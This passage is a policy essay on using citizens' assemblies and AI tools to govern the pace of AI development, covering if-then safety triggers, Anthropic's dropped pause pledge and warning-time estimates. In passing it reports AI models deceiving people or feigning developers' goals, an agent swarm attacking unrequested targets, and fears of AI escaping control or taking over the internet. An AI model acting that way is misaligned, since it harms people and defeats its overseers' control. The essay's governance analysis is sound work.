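California has used AI to consult the public after an emergency. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes Engaged California, a state programme that first asked for the public's views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Software can sort thousands of such comments into themes, which would take officials a long time by hand. The consultation was about rebuilding, which takes years, and not about what to do while the fires were burning. Weinberg does not report how organisers found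 participants or how long the state took to respond.

Weinberg worries that a fast summary will lose uncommon views. In one invented example, 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them raise its effects on a particular immigrant neighbourhood. Software could group those 200 comments under "community impact", and officials would never learn what the problem was. Weinberg wants organisers to show participants how the software classified their comments and let them object. That seems right, but the schedule has to allow time for it, and few of Habermolt's users corrected their agents.

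### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's essay, which appeared in August 2026, tries to combine the speed of Anthropic's interviews with the depth of an assembly. She would start with whatever can be done quickly and replace it as time allows:

1. **An AI consultation.** Companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months, showing where regions disagree.
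2. **An online deliberation.** People from around the world discuss the draft with each other in real time, helped by AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries and regions hold assemblies, ideally with referendums, and send their results to a global assembly that can "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier texts.

The companies can reach a very large number of people. OpenAI said in June that ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, and Google and Meta report similar numbers for their assistants. Landemore argues that the world will at least have a draft if time runs out early, and that otherwise the slower stages will take over before anyone treats the draft as final.

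She concedes that the people who answered might not represent humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. She replies that the men who wrote most early democratic constitutions excluded women from drafting them, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions.

In the case she is most worried about, however, there are no later versions of the text, which is when the consultation's mistakes matter most. Correcting those constitutions took many decades, and the AI consultation exists because there may be only months. A larger sample wouldn't remove its mistakes either. Suppose half of all adults use chatbots, and 60% of users but only 30% of everyone else want companies to develop AI faster. A consultation of users would put support at 60% whether ten thousand or ten million people answered, even though support among all adults was 45%.

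Landemore also accepts that the AI models could distort what people told them. She cites an investigation by The Economist comparing 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society, and they tended to flatten the differences between people's moral views. A model summarising answers from around the world might shift them towards its own views.

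The companies' control of the process is another concern. If a single model wrote the draft, the only explanation for its choices would come from the company that built it. Landemore suggests having several models debate the text, which would leave a record of the positions they took and dropped, but she grants that a few companies would still control all of them. This is one reason she wants public bodies involved later. She asks governments to fund the assemblies and commit to acting on the results, and the United Nations to convene the global one.

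Her evidence that the AI consultation would work is weaker than she suggests. She tells Anthropic's chief executive that his own researchers have "already proved" it can work, citing the publicly written constitution of 2023 and the interviews of 2025. But the public in only one country wrote the constitution, and the interviews asked people about their hopes for AI but produced no rules. Nobody has yet turned answers from people in many countries into a text that most of them then accepted.

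The draft would also take months to write, so it couldn't settle a question that had to be decided within days. It would work as a set of standing principles, but somebody would need a duty to apply them, and Maryland's ventilator plan failed on that point. Landemore expects the constitution to bind only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation and over decades. She would also deny joint safety research and preferential access to chips to countries and companies that refuse to take part. That could work faster if enough governments agreed to it.

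### Critics of technological fixes

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticise "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems. They think supporters of AI-assisted deliberation have misdiagnosed the problem. They argue that people who treat speed, scale and translation as the obstacles stop asking who has power. In their view, democracy depends on mass organisations such as parties, trade unions and social movements, which can fight for their members' interests. They think a citizens' assembly treats people as individuals, and that adding AI separates them further.

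Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed the 2023 European Citizens' Panel on virtual worlds. The organisers gave members goggles and had them create avatars in a virtual version of the European Commission. The technology added nothing to the discussion and made it harder for older and less technical members to take part. The session ended up running almost entirely on ordinary video calls. The panel's recommendations were friendly to business. Oleart and Palomo Hernández suspect that institutions and companies use such events to make decisions look democratic.

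They are harsher about Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which they call "deliberation without citizens" because its participants never argue with each other. They also object that citizens should be questioning the power of the companies that now supply the tools for doing so. They cite the Stanford lab and Landemore, who advised an OpenAI programme on public input in 2023, as examples of researchers too close to those companies. Landemore seems to share some of the worry. They quote her as saying in 2024 that technology companies' "incentives are completely misaligned with the common good."

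The point about ownership is strong, and Landemore's debate between models doesn't fully answer it. A company that runs a consultation and sells the product under discussion can choose the questions, the summary and the publication date. A public body could reduce the problem by writing the questions itself, running open software on its own computers and publishing the anonymised answers for others to analyse.

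Oleart and Palomo Hernández's broader argument doesn't favour slow assemblies over fast ones, since they object to both. It may suggest a quicker way for the public to have a say, though they don't make this point themselves. A trade union or patients' group has staff, elected leaders and a telephone number, so officials could consult it the same day, as they consulted companies before withdrawing Fable 5. But such groups speak only for their members, and their leaders may not know what members think about a question nobody has raised before.

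Taiwan's fraud act seems to have resulted mostly from the government's existing programme and ordinary legislation, though the assembly probably contributed a little. But support for disclosing algorithms collapsed once people had talked about it, which a minister or union leader would have been unlikely to guess.

### What people learn by deliberating

DemocracyNext is more sympathetic to AI but worries about what participants lose when AI does their work. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) list seven abilities that people exercise in an assembly: reflecting on their own values, reasoning about evidence, holding a dialogue, being open about feelings and conflict, working towards a shared judgement, imagining alternatives, and facilitating a group. They call these "muscles" because they think people lose them without practice.

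They sort uses of AI by what participants lose. Translation, captions and transcription save time and remove almost nothing that participants would have learned from. An AI-written first summary of a discussion replaces some of the participants' thinking, which may be acceptable if the group then checks and rewrites it. Having AI make sense of the discussion, or facilitate it, removes the activity that made it deliberation. Practitioners told them that handing a group an AI summary of "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions.

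The Taiwanese assembly partly met this standard. Participants argued with each other directly, but software set the speaking order and time limits, and Chwalisz and colleagues count AI moderators that decide who speaks when as a harmful use. A human facilitator might have let someone finish a painful story about losing their savings. But the 44 groups would have needed 44 facilitators on the same afternoon, and a ministry in a hurry might not have found them.

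One reply is that citizens should train before an emergency, as hospital staff do. They can practise in ordinary, slow assemblies and then use faster tools when they have only a week. Chwalisz and colleagues say that the same tool can be good in one setting and bad in another, which leaves room for this approach. But somebody has to keep holding the slow assemblies, and a government that has bought a fast system may see little reason to pay for both.

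This practice also reaches few people. If each of the 1,000 or so assemblies held worldwide had 100 members, only about 100,000 people have ever taken part. That is too few to change how a society argues, so for now the loss from a faster assembly would fall mainly on its own members. Chwalisz and colleagues would answer that this is a reason to hold many more assemblies.

They have a better argument about the quality of the recommendations. People who understand why others object to a plan can fix its weaknesses, whereas a system that only combines opinions tends to return the average of what everyone already thought. This matters in a crisis too, when a flawed plan may be hard to withdraw.

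Much of their case is still a hypothesis. They admit that few of these tools have been properly tested, and that they had to reason about the likely effects. By their definition, a tool strengthens an ability if people keep that ability after the tool is gone. To test this, researchers could have some groups deliberate with an AI moderator and others with a human one, then give every group a new question to discuss without a moderator. If the groups that had used AI did as well as the others, organisers in a hurry would have much less reason to avoid AI moderators.

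## Triggers agreed in advance, and decisions made to wait

Faster tools are little use if nobody starts deliberating in time. A trigger can settle in advance when deliberation starts, for instance by requiring a government to convene a citizens' panel once AI systems reach a stated level of ability. A stronger trigger would also delay the decision by requiring companies to stop work on those systems until the panel had reported.

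### The parts of a trigger

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is the standard account of triggers for AI. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He has a personal stake in the subject, because he is married to Anthropic's president and, as he discloses, has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

An if-then commitment takes the form "if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place", and the developer has to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

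| Part of the trigger | In Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| What testers measure | How much the model helps a malicious novice who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months |
| Threshold | The novice would have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10% |
| Required action | Stop users from getting such advice, and store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it |
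| Who declares the threshold met | The developer or a regulator |
| Who verifies this | Mostly the developer at first, and outside auditors later |
| What happens by default | The developer may not release the model, or even store it, until the protections are ready |

Nobody can test this threshold directly, because that would mean letting volunteers make weapons. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the protections become compulsory when tests show a model is getting close.

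The 10% figure is partly a judgement about how much danger people should accept. If ten people a year tried to make such a weapon with the model's help, a 10% chance of success would mean about one attack a year, and a 1% chance would mean about one a decade. A citizens' assembly could recommend the figure and let specialists design the tests.

A trigger can also depend on events. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a proposal for a blueprint that would match conditions, including harms that have already happened, with possible policy responses. Citizens might find it easier to judge a condition such as "an AI agent has shut down a hospital's computers" than one based on an AI model's score on a biology test. The drawback is that a trigger based on harm prompts action only after the harm has happened.

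### Who has set the thresholds

So far, companies have set most of these triggers. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks with something like Karnofsky's tripwires. Under OpenAI's framework, the company would not release a model that reached a "high" level of capability without further protections, and it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level. Google DeepMind defined its levels but decided case by case which protections to apply at each. Two of the companies planned to involve their boards or wider staff in the key decisions.

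At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. According to the text Karnofsky quotes, each company would define thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and explain how it chose those thresholds. Another clause asks companies to explain how, if at all, they involve outsiders, including the public, so a company could keep its promise without consulting any citizens.

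Some proposals would take the decision away from companies but still give it to specialists. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for countries to pause once AI comes too close to escaping human control, and would let national AI safety institutes decide when that point has been reached. A reader, harfe, complained that this left the crucial details for later.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

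The best-known trigger, Anthropic's commitment to pause, didn't last. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and required stronger protections at each one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

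On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that competition had grown and effective regulation was lacking.

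Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image comes from Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People who agree on triggers in advance do so because they, too, expect to be tempted later. If a company can drop its triggers whenever the temptation becomes strong, it has only forecast its own behaviour, which is much weaker than making a commitment.

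Anthropic's argument about competitors still has some force. If the company paused alone, it might lose its influence without making anyone safer. Karnofsky foresaw this problem in 2024 and suggested an escape clause that would let a company suspend its commitments only if a rival that didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. He also warned that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

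Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains some checks. It provides for risk reports and external review, makes recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. But Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) says that the company now decides whether to continue development. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless.

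OpenAI's August 2026 pause followed a finding under its own safety rules, so voluntary thresholds can prompt action, and calling them worthless goes too far. But OpenAI set that threshold, judged whether the model had met it and decided when to resume.

Anthropic also revised its policy three more times by 26 May, about once a month, according to its list of versions. At that rate, an assembly that spent 8.5 months considering the policy would report on a version about eight revisions out of date. Citizens would do better to write their own trigger and require the company to get a panel's consent before suspending it.

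Thresholds can also slip without anybody formally changing them. *Retroactive if-then commitments* imagines what a cautious person would have written in 2020, such as a commitment to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause now. Perhaps, though, people in 2020 would have picked bad thresholds, because they knew little about how these behaviours would appear. A record of who chose a threshold and why would make it easier to tell whether a later departure from it reflects learning or backsliding.

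### What the law requires

GovAI says frameworks like Anthropic's have become a foundation for regulation, citing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their thresholds, follow the framework and report serious incidents. Developers still choose the thresholds, and they can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. So the law makes it harder to break a promise secretly, but a company can still drop a promise to pause.

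Thresholds written into law can go out of date. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released this year used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Depending on how regulators count later rounds of training, some of the world's most capable models may fall below the threshold.

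The federal framework for early government access to models is officially voluntary. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and noted that legislation "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

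### How much warning a trigger gives

A trigger that convenes an assembly has to go off early enough for the assembly to finish. If a capability grows at a steady exponential rate, the warning time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the warning level and the threshold of concern.

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a warning set at a quarter of the threshold comes two doublings, or 7.2 months, before the threshold is reached. A one-off assembly that takes 8.5 months, including the official response, would finish more than a month too late. To finish in time, it would need a warning 2.4 doublings ahead, at about a fifth of the threshold.

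Suppose progress then speeds up and the doubling time falls to 1.8 months. The same warning would now come 4.25 months before AI crosses the threshold. If organisers spent two months on design and two on the lottery, the members would have been meeting for about a week by then.

Delays also shorten the warning. Testers need time to measure a model and publish the result, and companies have better models than the ones they sell. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's disclosures included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was well ahead of the company's best public model. If measurement takes one month and internal models are three months ahead, the public learns of each advance four months late.

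| Process | Time needed | Warning level, doubling every 3.6 months | Warning level, doubling every 1.8 months | With a four-month delay, 3.6 months | With a four-month delay, 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off assembly | 8.5 months | 19% of the threshold | 4% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Standing assembly | 4.5 months | 42% | 18% | 19% | 4% |
| Two-week panel | 0.5 months | 91% | 82% | 42% | 18% |

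Suppose a government decides that AI becomes a serious concern once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, public models will reach 160 hours in a little over nine months, so organisers of a one-off assembly have about three weeks left to start. With the four-month delay, they should have started more than three months ago. The 160-hour figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows what time horizon would be dangerous.

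The steady trend is also an assumption. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic in October put the acceleration there at about a factor of two on well-specified tasks. This makes the faster columns worth planning for, though it doesn't necessarily mean the doubling time is about to fall to 1.8 months, since recent public models already reflect some of the acceleration. Progress could also slow, or a specific dangerous ability could appear suddenly while the average kept rising smoothly.

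An early warning will sometimes be a false alarm, and how much harm that does depends on the action it triggers. Convening an assembly too soon wastes some public money and takes up some of the members' weekends, but halting a training run too soon could cost a company a fortune. It therefore makes sense to have two thresholds, a low one for starting deliberation and a higher one for stopping training.

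Measurements from inside companies could shorten the delay. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. He wants developers to use this measure, called perplexity or loss, in shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

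Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could presumably stay within the limit while making its models much more capable in that stage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who also doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

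Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures could be easier for an assembly to understand than perplexity. A trigger such as "convene the panel when AI does half of a company's research" would still need somebody, preferably outside the company, to define "half".

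### Making the decision wait

Citizens could also get more time if AI developers slowed down. Halving the pace of progress doubles the length of every warning. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months, a warning at a quarter of the threshold would give 14.4 months' notice, enough time for a one-off assembly even after a four-month delay. Developers would have to slow down considerably, but not stop completely.

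The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. This reverses the usual default, as in Karnofsky's scheme, that companies may continue until a test shows danger.

The statement didn't set out how to measure public buy-in. Polls are an obvious candidate. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending partly on the wording. In another poll, cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. These are large majorities,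 but Taiwan's assembly showed how far support for a proposal can fall once people discuss it. A decision to lift a prohibition would deserve at least as much discussion as the assembly's proposals received.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the United States to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but said that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

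Amodei went further on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He cited the faster progress and the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

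His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators.

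Amodei says that pacing would also bring more time for "necessary public deliberations", but none of his three steps sets any up. His "democratic coordination" means agreements between companies in democracies. A slowdown on these terms could last two years without giving citizens any more say than before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but his company's lead is a good reason for somebody else to help set the pace.

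In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

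Landemore and Tang (2026) answered Amodei's first essay less than two weeks after it appeared, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They want a citizens' assembly to help set the pace. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Their argument depends on the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, but then the stag escapes. Everybody prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only out of fear that somebody else will.

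Here the stag stands for a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare stands for the lead a company or country gets by racing ahead alone. The following invented payoffs illustrate the game, where each number is what one company gets.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company is sure that its rival will slow down, it should slow down too, since 4 is better than 3. If it is sure that the rival will race, it should race. If it is unsure, it should slow down only if it thinks the rival has more than a two in three chance of slowing down. Better information about the rival could therefore be enough to end the race, without a world government to punish cheats.

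Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification, but the companies would bring them in and set the thresholds they used, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the result. A representative assembly with no stake in the race might be more credible.

The argument fails if racing alone is worth more than a shared slowdown. If the 3 in the table were a 5, the company would do better by racing whatever its rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance can't solve. President Trump seems to see the contest with China that way. Hendrix reports that he rejected calls for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but governments decide based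 on what they believe the payoffs to be.

An assembly might change those beliefs a little, for instance by showing leaders that their citizens would support restraint. It would have to depend on evaluators to detect a secret training run, and even they can struggle. In the Anthropic assessment, much of the evidence that the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

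Its independence would be hard to protect too. If 1,000 members reflected the world's population, roughly 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. American officials might object to those numbers, and Chinese members might reasonably fear reprisals at home if they criticised their government's AI programme. Organisers could hold secret votes, but they couldn't easily stop a government from choosing who attended. Amodei mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is slight evidence that the two governments can cooperate on something smaller.

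Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year slowdown postponed advances that would prevent 5% of those deaths, 3 million more people would die. But cutting the risk that AI kills everybody by 0.04 percentage points would save about as many lives on average, counting only people alive today. Whether a slowdown saves lives overall therefore depends almost entirely on how much it reduces that risk, which nobody can estimate well.

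This is a good question for citizens, because answering it means weighing patients' need for new treatments now against the risk to everyone. At present, company leaders answer it. Austin quotes Altman saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. An assembly that included seriously ill people might accept more risk than Austin expects, but its members would at least have had a say.

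The most practical difficulty is that the assembly doesn't exist. In early 2024 Landemore described plans to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at a United Nations summit that September. More than two and a half years after she wrote, she and Tang were still making the case for one that could set the pace of AI. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing its community assemblies in September 2026. If a national assembly takes 8.5 months, a global one will probably take longer, because it would involve dozens of languages and have no single authority to commission it.

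A slowdown would give organisers time to create the assembly, but Landemore and Tang want the assembly partly to make a slowdown possible. Companies and governments could avoid this circularity by starting a short slowdown on their own authority. They could agree that it would end after six months unless a citizens' body extended it, much as Ackerman would make emergency powers lapse without a vote. Six months would be too short to build a global assembly from nothing, so national panels might have to approve the first extension.

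A standing body would make this easier. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative people who would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. The council would select constitutions for AI models, but a similar one could consider how fast companies should go. Its members would need regular new briefings, since time horizons would grow about a hundredfold during their term if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.
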